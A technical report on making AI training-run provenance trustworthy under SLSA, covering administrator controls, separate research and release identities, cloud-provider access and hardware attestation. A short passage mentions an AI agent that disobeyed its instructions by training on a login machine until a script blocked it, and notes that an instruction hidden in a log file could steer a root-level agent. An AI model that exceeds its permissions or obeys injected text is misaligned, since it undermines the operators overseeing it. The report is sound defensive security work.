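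Level 3 can guard against the project owner because she is outside the control plane, which can monitor her actions and log them in a record she can't edit. An administrator can change the monitoring program. If the lab added a provenance field stating that no administrator had touched the run, a system under the administrators' control would fill it in, and a dishonest administrator would have good reason to leave it unchanged. A stricter signature wouldn't help, because SLSA lists access to the control plane's cryptographic secrets among platform administrators' capabilities.

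The standard's first draft had rules on this, including that all physical and remote access to the platform's infrastructure and secrets be approved, logged and audited. SLSA 1.2 mentions them only as possible material for a future Platform Operations track. For now, a verifier has to ask the lab what stops its administrators from abusing their access and who reads the logs, then decide whether to believe the answers.

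### Ways to divide the power

A lab can't remove its administrators, but it can prevent any one person from both altering a run and producing a clean record of it.

The signing service is the first thing to protect because everything else depends on it. It should run on a machine that researchers can't log in to, and its key should stay in dedicated storage that only the service's account can use. SLSA suggests a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. On a Slurm cluster, the provenance key must also be separate from the MUNGE key, which every node has. Ideally, different engineers administer the signing service and the nodes. That may be unrealistic with only a handful of infrastructure staff, in which case the lab should disclose the overlap in the documentation for builder.id.

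Researchers should not have root on the nodes that train release models. They also shouldn't have indirect routes to root, such as permission to start "privileged" containers, which have nearly unrestricted access to the machine. Kubernetes recommends running pods with powerful permissions on as few nodes as possible and away from less trusted pods, so that someone who breaks out of a container finds little of value on the same machine. For the same reason, the signing service shouldn't share a node with anyone's experiment.

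The platform should also fetch the training code directly from the repository and record where it came from. This is SLSA's remedy for an adversary who downloads the official source, changes it locally and asks for a build from the changed copy. It would be a big change on most Slurm clusters, where researchers run whatever is in their own directories. Two jobs by the same researcher also normally run under the same Linux account, so one can rewrite files that the other is using. SLSA's examples of platforms that fail Level 3 include one that runs all of a project's builds on one machine under one Linux user. A release job should get its own account and freshly installed nodes.

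Labs often keep preprocessed training data in a shared cache so that later jobs don't have to prepare it again. If researchers can write to that cache, one of them could alter the data for a release run while the provenance still lists the original dataset. SLSA requires either that only the control plane can write to a cache or that each entry has its own Level 3 provenance.

The usual controls on administrators are approval by a second person and logs stored where the administrator can't edit them. Much of an administrator's work is changing configuration, which the lab can keep in a code repository and have a program apply to the cluster. The highest level of SLSA's Source track, a separate set of levels for how organizations manage code, requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch. The lab could apply the same rule to changes to the Slurm controller's settings.

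SLSA acknowledges that two-person approval has limits. A repository administrator could switch off the review rule, make a change and switch the rule back on. Two employees could collude, or the reviewer could approve without reading, and SLSA has no remedy for either. Still, an adversary needs a dishonest or careless colleague, and a log that neither controls may later reveal what they did. These controls don't help if the lab's management wants a false record.

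Google has for years run a system of this general kind, Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks programs before they start on Borg, the company's internal cluster manager. It compares a program's build record with the service's policy, which can require that a second engineer reviewed the code and that the official build system compiled it. SLSA links to it as the case study for using the standard inside one organization, and Chaudhuri and colleagues name it among the systems that Google is adapting to AI models. Engineers can override the check in an emergency, but this leaves a record for later review.

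A training cluster could do something similar when a job arrives. Slurm plugins and Kubernetes webhooks can both inspect submissions, so either could refuse a release job whose container image lacks provenance or whose code nobody reviewed. Such a check covers only what goes into a job, so an administrator with root could still alter the training process after it starts.

### Emergency access

Suppose training hangs at three in the morning on day 17 of a run, and the on-call engineer can't find the cause without root access to a node. Forbidding that access would be unreasonable, because 2,048 GPUs would sit idle until a colleague woke up. The lab can let the engineer in through a gateway that grants root for an hour, logs the session off the node and has the signing service mark the run.

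The mark for emergency access works better as an entry in the provenance's externalParameters than as an extra field of the lab's own, because verifiers should reject unexpected values in externalParameters. SLSA allows extension fields such as "emergency access: yes", but consumers must ignore fields they don't recognize, so a standard verification tool would skip the lab's field and approve the run. SLSA also requires that ignoring an extension shouldn't turn a rejection into an acceptance. The lab could also sign the rest of the run under a different builder identity with a lower claimed level.

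The mark has to stay on every later checkpoint, since each is computed from the one before. The lab can remove it by returning to the last checkpoint from before the login, reinstalling the affected nodes and training that stretch again. With hourly checkpoints, the lab loses at most an hour of work, which is 2,048 GPU-hours or about 0.14% of the run. This only works if the signing service had already signed the hash of the earlier checkpoint. Otherwise, the engineer with root might have been able to alter that file too, and returning to it wouldn't justify removing the mark.

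### Separate identities for research and release

Most labs won't want these restrictions on every experiment, so they end up with a research partition, where people can change running jobs, and a release partition. The two need different builder identities and should have different signers because of how verifiers check signatures.

A verifier's software decides how far to trust provenance by looking up the public key that signed it together with the builder.id inside it. In the example, it might accept the release pair up to Level 3 and the research pair only up to Level 1. If a single key signed for both partitions, a researcher who found a flaw in the looser research setup could write the release partition's builder.id into a statement and get it signed, and the verifier would accept it up to Level 3. With separate keys, the same flaw would get her only a signature that the verifier doesn't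 accept for release models. The standard's stated reason for the rule is to keep a less secure mode from compromising a more secure one.

Two Slurm partitions under one controller may not be separate enough to have separate identities. They share administrators and, in the standard setup, a MUNGE key. If researchers have root on the research nodes, they can read the key and send the controller requests as any user, including requests about release jobs. The lab then has to withhold root from researchers on all nodes or give the release partition its own controller and key. Giving every team a private cluster would be a mistake, because SLSA advises organizations to concentrate trust in a few shared platforms that they can harden.

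Separate identities also leave a gap specific to training. A Build Level covers one build and doesn't depend on the levels of its inputs. A lab could therefore train for 29 days on the research partition, move the checkpoint to the release partition for the last day, and publish weights with genuine Level 3 provenance. The research checkpoint should appear under resolvedDependencies, but SLSA makes checking dependencies optional. A verifier who skipped that check would think all the training had run on the hardened platform, when the starting checkpoint was already nearly the finished model. The sensible policy is to require every checkpoint in the chain, back to the random initial weights, to come from the release identity.

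For the same reason, a lab can't promote a successful experiment to a release by signing it again with the release key. The lab can either publish the model under the research identity and accept the lower level, or repeat the run.

### Which interventions belong in the record

A 30-day run on 256 nodes will need intervention. Machines fail, and the controller can handle a dead node without human approval. Training also sometimes becomes unstable, and engineers then go back to an earlier checkpoint and change something. A person has to decide how to respond to the instability, and that decision affects the weights.

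A parameter belongs in externalParameters if someone outside the control plane had a choice over it that could influence the result. SLSA lets a platform omit parameters, such as a deadline or priority, if careful analysis shows they don't affect the build. That analysis matters for training. Raising a job's priority can't alter the weights, but a deadline can if the lab publishes whatever checkpoint exists when time runs out.

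| Intervention | Where it belongs in the provenance |
|---|---|
| The controller replaces a failed node with an identical spare and resumes from the latest checkpoint | The checkpoint's hash in resolvedDependencies; the node swap in internalParameters, if anywhere |
| An engineer raises the job's priority | Nowhere |
| The infrastructure team updates the GPU driver between restarts | The optional field for versions of the platform's components |
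| A researcher chooses to resume from an older checkpoint | externalParameters, with the hash in resolvedDependencies |
| A researcher skips part of the training data | externalParameters |
| A researcher lowers the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights | externalParameters |
| A researcher fixes a bug in the training code | externalParameters for the new code reference, with the commit in resolvedDependencies |
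| The run continues on fewer nodes | externalParameters if a researcher chose this; internalParameters if the platform follows a fixed rule |
| A researcher opens a shell in the running job | externalParameters, including what she did there |

A change that a researcher requests should not be filed under internalParameters just because the lab routes such changes through its infrastructure team. For example, a researcher might message an administrator to ask for a lower learning rate, and the administrator might then type in the new value. The message is still an outside influence on the build, so Level 3 provenance has to include it.

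A run with 20 interventions would then have provenance full of one-off values that a verifier can't interpret. When a build's parameters are a long list of commands that changes every time, SLSA recommends keeping the commands in a configuration file in the source repository and putting only the repository in externalParameters. Applied to training, that means stopping the job, committing the new learning rate or the list of skipped data to the repository, and starting a new job from the last checkpoint. The verifier can then read the interventions as a series of commits, each with an author and perhaps a reviewer.

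Whether an intervention was reasonable is a separate question. A verifier may readily accept a lower learning rate but still ask why somebody skipped 40 billion words of data on day 19.

### When an AI agent submits the job

Researchers increasingly have AI agents launch training jobs for them, and the scheduler has to run those jobs under some identity. The easy option is to let the agent use the researcher's account. The agent then has all her permissions, including administrator rights if she has them, and Slurm's records show her name whether she or the agent submitted the job.

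The alternative is to give the agent a service account with narrower rights, such as permission to submit to the research partition and nothing else. This makes it easier to trace what happened and limits the damage. The limits should be in the permissions as well as the prompt, because an agent may not follow its instructions, as with the one that trained on a login machine until a wrapper script prevented it.

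SLSA's Build track has no category for agents, but its Source track defines a "trusted robot" as automation that an organization authorizes to act in defined contexts, and whose identity and code no one person can influence. A researcher's agent doesn't meet that definition, because she writes its instructions and can change them. Like her, it should count as a tenant. But an agent with root that the infrastructure team uses to restart jobs or repair nodes is an administrator, and an instruction hidden in a log file it reads could affect every run on the cluster.

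SLSA warns that one person who controls several accounts can get around two-person approval by using one account to approve what another proposed, and it names robot accounts as a common way to do this. It suggests barring robots from contributing code or requiring more human reviews. For changes that a robot writes, it asks for two human reviewers. A lab that lets agents propose changes to release runs should also require two human reviewers, because otherwise a researcher and her agent could count as the two parties.

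Whether a human or an agent picked the learning rate makes little difference to the provenance. The value goes into externalParameters either way, and SLSA doesn't require provenance to identify the person who requested the build. The lab should still record both the agent and the employee it acted for, because the agent's identity matters for deciding what the account may do and who is responsible for it.

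### What separation costs

These controls can slow research down. Researchers find bugs by logging in to a node, attaching a debugger and changing a line of code to see what happens. If each of those steps required a commit, a reviewer and a new job, an afternoon's work could take a week. In a small lab, the only person who understands the problem well enough to review the change might be the person who wrote it.

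The usual reply is that only release runs need the restrictions, and the delay to those runs seems bearable. Suppose the 30-day run needs 20 human interventions, and waiting for a second person adds 20 minutes to each while every GPU sits idle. That comes to 400 minutes, or about 13,700 GPU-hours, which is 0.9% of the run. This is a lot of computing, but a bad week of hardware problems could waste more.

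This reply works only if the lab knows beforehand which runs it will release. It surely does for a month-long run on 2,048 GPUs. Shorter jobs, such as the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, are less predictable, and the version the lab publishes may have started as somebody's experiment. But those jobs are small enough to repeat. Three days on 16 nodes takes 9,216 GPU-hours, about 0.6% of the big run, and the lab could repeat the job on the release partition once it knew which settings it wanted. The second model won't be identical to the first, so the lab would also have to repeat its evaluations, and some researchers will hate publishing anything other than the exact weights that scored well.

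Leaving research entirely open would also be a mistake. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said its commercial products and large models were unaffected, and it disputed reports of more than $10 million in damage. In November, Chinese media reported that it was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. If ByteDance's account is right, a policy of protecting only release runs would have left the project exposed.

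Provenance wouldn't have been much use there anyway, because it helps a verifier judge a finished model, and SLSA's guidance on assessing build platforms excludes attacks that merely stop builds from working. A research partition can do without release signatures and two-person approval, but it still needs ordinary barriers between users' jobs, including separate accounts, file permissions and no shared root access.

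## What power does the cloud provider keep over a lab's cluster?

Accounts, file permissions and two-person approval limit what the lab's own employees can do, but the provider's staff can reach the machines without an account on the lab's cluster, through the firmware, the network and sometimes the operating system. How much they can change depends largely on what the lab rents.

A lab can rent bare metal or virtual machines and run its own scheduler on them, or it can use managed Kubernetes or managed Slurm, where the provider runs the scheduler. The table shows who usually controls what, though products and contracts differ.

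| | Bare metal, lab's scheduler | Virtual machines, lab's scheduler | Provider-managed Kubernetes | Provider-managed Slurm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root on the host | The lab | The provider; the lab has root only inside its virtual machines | The provider; often the lab too, if the nodes are bare metal | Depends on the nodes underneath, as in the other columns |
| Scheduler's controller and database | The lab | The lab | The provider (API server and etcd) | The provider, though they may run inside the lab's own cluster |
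| Firmware and management controllers | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Network cards | The provider; the lab too, if the card trusts its host | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Storage | Usually the provider | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Replacing a node during a run | The provider swaps the hardware; the lab admits the new node | The lab requests a new virtual machine; the provider chooses the host | Often the provider's automation | Often the provider's automation, within the lab's settings |
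| Platform operator | The lab | The lab | The provider; jointly with the lab if the lab adds its own scheduler | The provider; jointly with the lab if the lab signs the provenance |

### Bare metal

Frontier labs rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the provider only read-only access, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. But that restriction applies to accounts, and the provider still has the management controllers, which let a technician switch a server off, open its console and start it from a different disk image.

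In the 256-node example, a technician could do this to one node on day 12, edit its disk and start it again. The lab would see a node disappear for a few minutes, much as it would after an ordinary hardware fault. Disk encryption would make the edit harder if the provider didn't have the key. Without encryption, the technician could copy the node's MUNGE key and gain authority over the whole cluster.

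Some providers have a simpler way to get access. Nanos and colleagues found a cluster where the provider could use its infrastructure key to get root on every node without a password, and the provider confirmed that it had set this up. A lab can leave such a key out if it installs Linux itself, as in the example, but has to look for one if it accepts the provider's disk image.

Some of the provider's software remains even when a lab rents servers without a hypervisor. CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, puts an Nvidia BlueField-3 card in each bare-metal node of its Kubernetes service. The card is a small computer that runs its own Linux, independently of the server's operating system. It handles network booting, enforces security policies and runs the firewall. Even if the lab has root on the server, its traffic passes through this card, which the provider programs.

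By default, these cards trust the server they sit in. Nanos and colleagues point out that this is wrong for a GPU cloud, where the customer often has root on the server and can use it to reach the card and even install new software there. Nvidia also offers a "zero-trust" mode that blocks access to the card from the server. The provider needs that mode to protect its other customers. The lab benefits too, because reinstalling a server doesn't reinstall its card, so an earlier customer's changes could remain. But in that mode the lab can't inspect the card from the server and has to trust the provider about what is on it.

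### Virtual machines

In a virtual machine, the lab has root on its own operating system, but the provider controls the hypervisor, which can ordinarily read and change the memory of the virtual machines it runs. The lab can still run its own scheduler. ParallelCluster, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), builds clusters that use the Slurm scheduler out of AWS virtual machines. In a guide by AWS Labs, the customer's administrators create the accounting database, connect it to the cluster and add each user on the head node. The job records therefore belong to the lab, although AWS owns the machines that store them.

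It isn't always obvious which of the two forms a lab has rented. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, reports that the neocloud Nebius runs customers' workloads in virtual machines even when the customer rents all eight GPUs in a server. The virtual machines belong to a Kubernetes cluster that the customer can use. Nebius manages that cluster from a second Kubernetes cluster, which only it can access. A contract for "256 full nodes" could therefore include a hypervisor, and the documentation for builder.id should state whether it does.

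### When the provider runs Kubernetes

With managed Kubernetes, the provider runs the API server and the etcd database. AWS takes responsibility for both in its Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS). In its own service, CoreWeave also runs the scheduler and the controllers, and it tells customers not to modify the components it installs because its automation will reverse the changes. The customer keeps control of its workloads, its section of the cluster and its access rules, within limits that CoreWeave sets.

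The provider then holds the job records as well as the machines. This can still be true when the lab installs its own queueing software. CoreWeave's documentation uses the example of Kueue, an open-source program that the customer installs and operates, with its own queues and quotas. Kueue keeps its queues and jobs as Kubernetes objects, so the provider's etcd database stores them with everything else, including the record of which job the lab chose to run next. The lab is still an operator, but a verifier has to count the provider among the parties who could rewrite a job's history before the signing service reads it.

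Responsibility for the nodes varies by provider and service. In ordinary EKS, the customer can manage its own nodes, while Auto Mode makes AWS responsible for their configuration, patching and health. CoreWeave supplies the operating system image and the GPU and network drivers for every node. Customers choose when to install a new version, but if their current one has reached end of life, CoreWeave moves them to a supported version itself. A lab should check the end-of-life dates before it starts a 30-day run.

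CoreWeave's clusters also include CrowdStrike security software by default. According to a CrowdStrike customer story, CoreWeave tested the software by automatically placing an agent on a tenth of its worker nodes. The agent monitored every container on those nodes, including customers' own. The story is marketing, but CrowdStrike has little reason to exaggerate how many of its clients' customers it monitors. The agent adds another supplier to the trusted platform, and a lab could easily leave the agent out of its documentation.

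The provider's most important power during a run is replacing nodes. CoreWeave detects faulty GPUs, stops the scheduler from placing work on the affected node and replaces failed hardware automatically. The customer has to save checkpoints often and tolerate the loss of a node. Most labs want automatic replacement when a node fails overnight. It also means that a machine the lab didn't choose joins the run, receives the current weights and contributes to every later update. One node is 0.4% of the example cluster, but in the usual method of training, all the nodes average their calculations at each step, so a compromised replacement could influence the weights even if the other 255 were untouched. A lab that runs its own scheduler on bare metal also gets replacement hardware from the provider, but it can install its own software before admitting the node.

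### When the provider runs Slurm

Managed Slurm services differ most in where they put the controller. The AWS Parallel Computing Service starts the controller in an account that AWS owns, while the compute nodes are in the customer's account. A virtual network card in the customer's network connects the two. In May 2025, AWS added managed accounting, so the service can also run the database of past jobs (AWS, 2025).

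Under this arrangement, the lab's engineers can't replace the controller program or edit the accounting database's files, two of the ways an infrastructure team could falsify a job's history without leaving a trace. A verifier who trusts AWS more than the lab might prefer the arrangement for that reason. But the lab still has root on the compute nodes, so it can change what a job does without changing AWS's records.

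SUNK, CoreWeave's system for running Slurm on Kubernetes, has a self-service mode in which CoreWeave provisions and operates the cluster for the customer. The Slurm controller and its MySQL database run inside the customer's Kubernetes cluster, and a management program outside that cluster maintains them. CoreWeave can change the controller from outside, and the lab's administrators may also be able to reach it from inside, depending on the permissions CoreWeave grants. This design is less useful to a verifier than the AWS one, because either the lab or CoreWeave might be able to alter the record.

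In the other mode, SUNK Standard, the lab installs and runs Slurm itself. Two labs with identical CoreWeave hardware could therefore have different platform operators, and a builder.id that named only "CoreWeave SUNK" would not identify the operator.

Nebius's contract terms for its managed Slurm service, published in February (Nebius, 2026), define both the cluster and its control plane as "operated by Nebius." Nebius warns that at the next update its management program will overwrite any Slurm settings changed from inside the cluster, so a lasting change has to go through Nebius's own console or interfaces. But the terms offer no guaranteed level of service and make no commitment about the accuracy of job records, and a verifier would need both from an operator.

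Google offers Slurm in two versions. Google Cloud's *Slurm orchestration in Cluster Director* describes one in which Google sets up the controller and the customer doesn't maintain it. Slurm checks the GPUs before each job starts and withdraws a node that fails. Google Cloud's *About Slurm on GKE* describes the other version, which leaves more to the customer. Google runs a management program in the control plane of Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its managed Kubernetes service, while the customer configures Slurm, controls who can submit jobs and looks after the accounting database. Google suggests Cloud SQL, which it also runs, for that database, so a lab that follows the suggestion still keeps its job history on a system Google administers.

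In all these services, the lab can still run the program that signs the provenance. If it does, the lab and the cloud provider jointly operate the build platform.

### What the provider can see

A provider's billing and inventory records show which machines it rented out, to which account, and when. They may also show the boot image, if the nodes start over the provider's network or from an image in its catalogue. On bare metal, the lab can later install a different operating system, which leaves the provider's record of the image out of date.

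Verifiers can use these facts because the lab can't easily invent them. In the example, the neocloud could confirm that one account had 256 nodes for at least 30 days, which is enough capacity for the 1.47 million GPU-hours in the lab's provenance. If the rental began a week after the training start date in the provenance, something in the provenance would be wrong. The rental record couldn't show that the GPUs spent the month training this particular model.

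Monitoring data gives the provider a more detailed view of the cluster. When Nanos and colleagues got into one provider's shared monitoring system, they found live GPU utilization, disk use for individual directories, and the names of Slurm projects and Kubernetes pods. Thirty days of steady load on all 2,048 GPUs in a cluster would be consistent with one long training run.

The cloud provider normally does not see the commit or the dataset, and the table shows how close each form of rental brings it to seeing them.

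| What the lab rents | What the provider's ordinary records show | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Machines, dates, account, repairs | Everything about individual jobs |
| Virtual machines | The same, with the machine image and each start and stop | Everything about individual jobs |
| Managed Kubernetes | The same, with each job's container image, command and start time | The contents of code and data that the job loads from elsewhere |
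| Managed Slurm | The same as for its nodes, with each job's submitter, nodes and exit status | The contents of code and data that the job loads from elsewhere |

A managed scheduler may record that a job ran "train.py" with a file called "release.yaml" without recording what either file contained. If the lab put the hashes of the commit and the data manifest in the command, the provider would have a dated copy of both hashes on its own systems. This record would prove only that the lab entered the hashes, since the provider doesn't check which code the job loaded, but it would stop the lab from choosing a more flattering commit afterwards.

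Security agents are an exception to the table. They often record the programs that start on a machine, along with their full command lines. If the provider receives those records, it may learn far more about a job than it does from its billing system, even on nodes where the lab runs its own scheduler.

### What providers promise about their own staff

Nearly every provider says it limits its employees' access to customers' systems. That claim may be backed by a technical barrier, an outside review, both or neither.

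AWS makes the most sweeping claim about its own lack of access. Its virtual machines run on the Nitro System, AWS hardware and software that do the jobs of a conventional hypervisor. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read a virtual machine's memory or get at customer data on encrypted disks. An employee repairing a server must use a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS says these restrictions are technical and that even its most senior administrators cannot bypass them.

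The outside evidence comes from NCC Group, a British security consultancy. According to Redford's *Public Report* (2023), AWS hired the firm to review Nitro's architecture in the last quarter of 2022, with a focus on these claims. AWS quotes NCC Group as finding no gaps, "as a matter of design", that would compromise them. A design review doesn't test whether the machines in the data centre match the design.

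AWS has since extended the claim to the control plane of EKS and hired NCC Group again. This second architecture review, conducted in the second quarter of 2025, examined how the system prevents AWS employees from accessing customers' content (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). NCC Group says it relied on design documents and statements from AWS staff, and can't vouch for the accuracy of that information or confirm that AWS built what the documents describe. Competent outsiders did examine the plans, which gives the claim some support, but less than AWS's phrase "independently validated" suggests.

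Both reviews are mainly about secrecy, whereas someone verifying provenance worries about tampering. The two overlap, since an employee who can't log in to a control plane can't edit its records by hand. AWS also says that audit logs, if the customer has turned them on, record whatever its staff do through a cluster's API. Those logs wouldn't record a direct write to etcd. To rule out such writes, the customer depends on a further claim that control plane machines can run only tested software from a trusted pipeline, which no employee can bypass.

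The design protects customers from an AWS engineer who acts alone, and if it works as described, it does so better than any policy could. But AWS owns the pipeline, so the company itself can still change the software on purpose. For most verifiers, the engineer acting alone is the realistic danger, because AWS would be risking an enormous business if it helped one customer lie about a training run.

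These reviews don't cover the managed Slurm service, so its customers have less evidence to rely on. AWS encrypts the service's stored data, using a key it owns unless customers choose one they manage. Outside auditors also assess the service under AWS's compliance programmes.

Google allows its staff access under supervision. Its engineers and support staff may sometimes need administrative access to the machines that host a customer's control plane, according to Google Cloud's *Verify Google connections to the GKE control plane*. Access Transparency can log this access for the customer, depending on the support package, and Access Approval lets the customer require Google to get permission first. Google Cloud also sells "control plane authority", a set of options for customers who want to see more of what Google does in the control plane. Google Cloud says its systems continuously check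 staff access to customer data and alert a security team to anything suspicious.

AWS's claim, if true, is stronger because it leaves nothing to supervise, but Google's arrangement may be easier for an outsider to use. A lab could turn on Access Approval before a run and afterwards give the verifier the log of every request. Google would produce the log, so it would help against a careless or dishonest Google employee but not Google itself.

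The two neoclouds offer less detail. CoreWeave says it processes customers' data only to operate and support its platform, and its documentation adds that it accesses data in storage only as needed for "critical operations". Neither statement specifies who decides what is critical, or whether the customer is told about the access. These promises are reasonable, but they also confirm that CoreWeave can access the data.

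Nebius relies on regular SOC 2 Type II audits of its products, in which an accredited firm examines a company's controls and tests whether they worked over a set period. This testing goes further than NCC Group's design reviews. But Nebius releases the report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement, which may not suit a regulator or a public model hub. A verifier who reads it should check whether it covers "processing integrity", an optional part of SOC 2 that is more relevant to tampering than the more common sections on security and confidentiality. Nebius' *Security you can rely on* describes how the company separates its customers from one another, including on the InfiniBand network, which is different from separating customers from Nebius' staff.

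### What happened when outsiders tested neoclouds

The SemiAnalysis tests are better evidence than a design review in one way, because the testers used real clusters. Between April and July 2026, they examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. Working from the customer's side, they compared software versions with public lists of known flaws and checked how each provider had configured its network, storage and monitoring. They also interviewed providers and their customers. They looked only for publicly known problems, some of them more than three years old.

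Testers found that on one InfiniBand network, the provider had created a private partition for them but left the default one active. A standard diagnostic command listed 532 hostnames and endpoints, including those of other customers. On another network, the testers had four nodes but could see 80. The shared monitoring system used a single access key that could read every customer's logs and measurements, including those of banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

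In the worst case, the provider had put several customers on the same Kubernetes nodes with software more than two years out of date. In an afternoon, the testers built a working attack and used it to run their own code in a second customer environment, which the provider had set up for the demonstration, so no real customer was affected. The provider's software came from vCluster. The company's reply, *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), blames the provider for ignoring vCluster's documentation. vCluster has an interest in blaming the provider, but Nanos and colleagues had said the same.

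It is harder to tell how common these faults are, because the article doesn't give the number of providers with each problem and mostly leaves them unnamed. The providers also supplied the test clusters, which may not have been typical. One provider blamed a missing security key on its rush to get the machines ready for the testers. Every provider fixed the reported faults or confirmed that a fix was on its way, so the results describe the middle of 2026 better than today.

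An outsider who gained some of the provider's power could threaten provenance. A lab that rents whole bare-metal servers doesn't share them with other customers, so it avoids attacks that break out of one customer's container or virtual machine into another's. It still shares networks, storage and monitoring with other customers, and the testers found faults in all three. Some providers had also left open the network that connects the management controllers. An intruder on that network might be able to restart a node from another disk image, as the provider's own technician can, and the lab would be even less likely to find out who did it.

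### Signing keys on rented machines

In the 256-node example, the signing service runs in the lab's office, where the neocloud can't reach it. Many labs would more naturally rent a machine for the service along with everything else. But the service has to load its key into memory to use it, and if the rented machine has no special protection, the provider may be able to access that memory.

On bare metal, the provider could restart the machine from its own image and copy the key from an unencrypted disk or, with more effort, use physical access to read it from memory. In a virtual machine, an ordinary hypervisor can read the memory directly. A lab on AWS would be relying on AWS's claims that its Nitro system prevents this. On managed Kubernetes, engineers might store the key as a Kubernetes secret, which would put it in etcd on the provider's control plane. Encrypting etcd helps if somebody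 steals a disk, but doesn't help much against a provider that also controls decryption.

A stolen signing key is worse than a tampered node. Whoever has the key can sign false provenance for any model, on any computer, without leaving a record in Slurm or the signing service. Special hardware can hold the key or shield a machine's memory from its host, though both protections have limits. A lab can also rent the signing machine from a different provider, which costs very little compared with 256 GPU nodes. The neocloud could still interfere with the training run, but it would no longer have access to the lab's key.

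## Can hardware attestation remove the cloud provider from the trusted parties?

Renting the signing machine from another company keeps the lab's key away from the neocloud, but the training still happens on the neocloud's servers. With hardware attestation, a chip in each server signs a report of the software the server has loaded, using a key that the server's administrators ordinarily can't read. A verifier can then check what a rented server was running without relying on the neocloud's records, as long as the chip is sound and nobody has tampered with it.

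### How a quote works

A quote is a hardware-signed report of measurements, which are hashes of what a machine has loaded. Producing and checking one takes four steps.

1. When the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it. The firmware hashes the bootloader, and the bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system.
2. Each hash goes into a register that software can add to but can't overwrite. The new value is H(old value ‖ new hash), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two strings.
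3. The verifier sends a random number, called a nonce. The chip signs the register's value together with the nonce, so nobody can pass off an old quote as a new one.
4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the chip's certificates back to the company that issued them, and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that good software would produce.

The firmware hashes the bootloader into a register before running it. A tampered bootloader can then report false hashes for everything that runs after it, but nothing it adds to the register will restore the expected value.

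Attestation compares the hash a node reports with a reference value, which somebody has to supply. Lilly (2026) argues in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* that a reported hash is meaningful only if an outsider can rebuild the software from its published source and get the same hash. Otherwise a lab could publish the hash of a doctored image as the reference value, and every node running that image would pass attestation.

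Many of these chips also let software add a short value to the report before the chip signs it. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build system that puts the hash of its SLSA provenance there. The chip's signature then covers the provenance, and the certificates for that signature lead back to AMD or Intel instead of to whoever runs the build platform. Arko and Asad both work for Confidential.ai, which develops Kettle.

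### Who controls the signing key

The value of a quote depends on who certifies the key that signs it. A physical TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a small security chip in the server, and its maker certifies its key. The chip records whatever hashes the firmware gives it, and on a rented server the provider maintains the firmware. The TPM also doesn't protect memory, so an intruder who gets in after boot can change a running job without changing the boot measurements.

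A virtual TPM does the job of a hardware TPM in software. The provider's hypervisor gives one to each virtual machine and controls its keys, so a quote from it does little to reassure a verifier who is worried about the provider.

A confidential virtual machine, a type of trusted execution environment (TEE), gives stronger protection. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, detects outside changes to it, and measures what the machine contained at launch. AMD or Intel certifies the key that signs this measurement. AWS sells something similar, Nitro Enclaves, but Arko and Asad point out that its certificates lead back to AWS, so the cloud provider vouches for its own machine.

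None of this covers the GPUs, where nearly all the training takes place. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode and produce their own signed reports, which Nvidia certifies. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a verifier that checks both an Intel quote for the virtual machine and a report from the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after that check succeeds. From then on, the hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and between the GPUs in the server.

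| Mechanism | What it measures | Who certifies the key | Can the provider's administrators change a running job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical TPM | Firmware, bootloader and operating system at boot | The TPM's maker | Yes |
| Provider's virtual TPM | The virtual machine's boot | The provider | Yes |
| AWS Nitro Enclave | The enclave's image | AWS | No, if AWS's design works as described |
| Confidential virtual machine | The virtual machine's contents at launch | AMD or Intel | Not through software, unless it has a flaw |
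| GPU in confidential mode | The GPU's firmware and settings | Nvidia | Not through software, if the processor's side is also confidential |

In the 256-node example, the lab rents bare metal, so the provider runs no hypervisor for the processor to exclude. The lab could install its own hypervisor and run each node as one large confidential virtual machine. The processor would then exclude a hypervisor run by the lab's infrastructure team. A verifier should like this arrangement because it keeps out both the lab's host administrators and the provider's, as long as the virtual machine's image has no login for either group.

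### The levels of SLSA's draft track

SLSA's draft Build Environment track arranges these mechanisms into three levels, which cover the build image (the template for each build environment) and the machines that start it.

Level 1 needs no special hardware. The image has its own signed provenance, which the platform checks before starting a machine from it. This check detects whether someone swapped the image on its way from its producer to the platform. Level 1 assumes full trust in everything else, including the cloud provider.

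At Level 2, the provider's hypervisor measures each machine as it boots, typically with a virtual TPM, and the control plane compares the quote with the reference values before giving the machine a job. This check helps if an intruder has stolen an administrator's password for the build platform. It only works if the image's builders removed the maintenance programs that clouds use for remote access. The lab must still fully trust the provider, because the provider's software takes the measurements.

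Level 3 moves that trust to hardware. It is meant to protect a build from malicious software in the provider's systems and from anyone who has stolen a provider administrator's credentials. The older draft says that in practice this requires a confidential virtual machine. A proposed revision by SLSA strongly recommends a TEE but would accept a TPM. Read literally, the revision would let a lab claim Level 3 on nodes whose memory the provider's administrators could still change, so a verifier should ask which mechanism the lab used.

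The lab's control plane stays trusted at all three levels. It checks the quotes, decides which machines get work and supplies the job's inputs. The proposed revision puts reducing that trust out of scope. Under the older draft, the control plane would have to lose back-door access to the build environment, such as SSH, before anyone could treat it as untrusted, and the risk of bad inputs would remain even then. The track can therefore reduce a verifier's dependence on the neocloud but not on the lab, so a regulator who doubts the lab would get little from a Level 3 claim alone.

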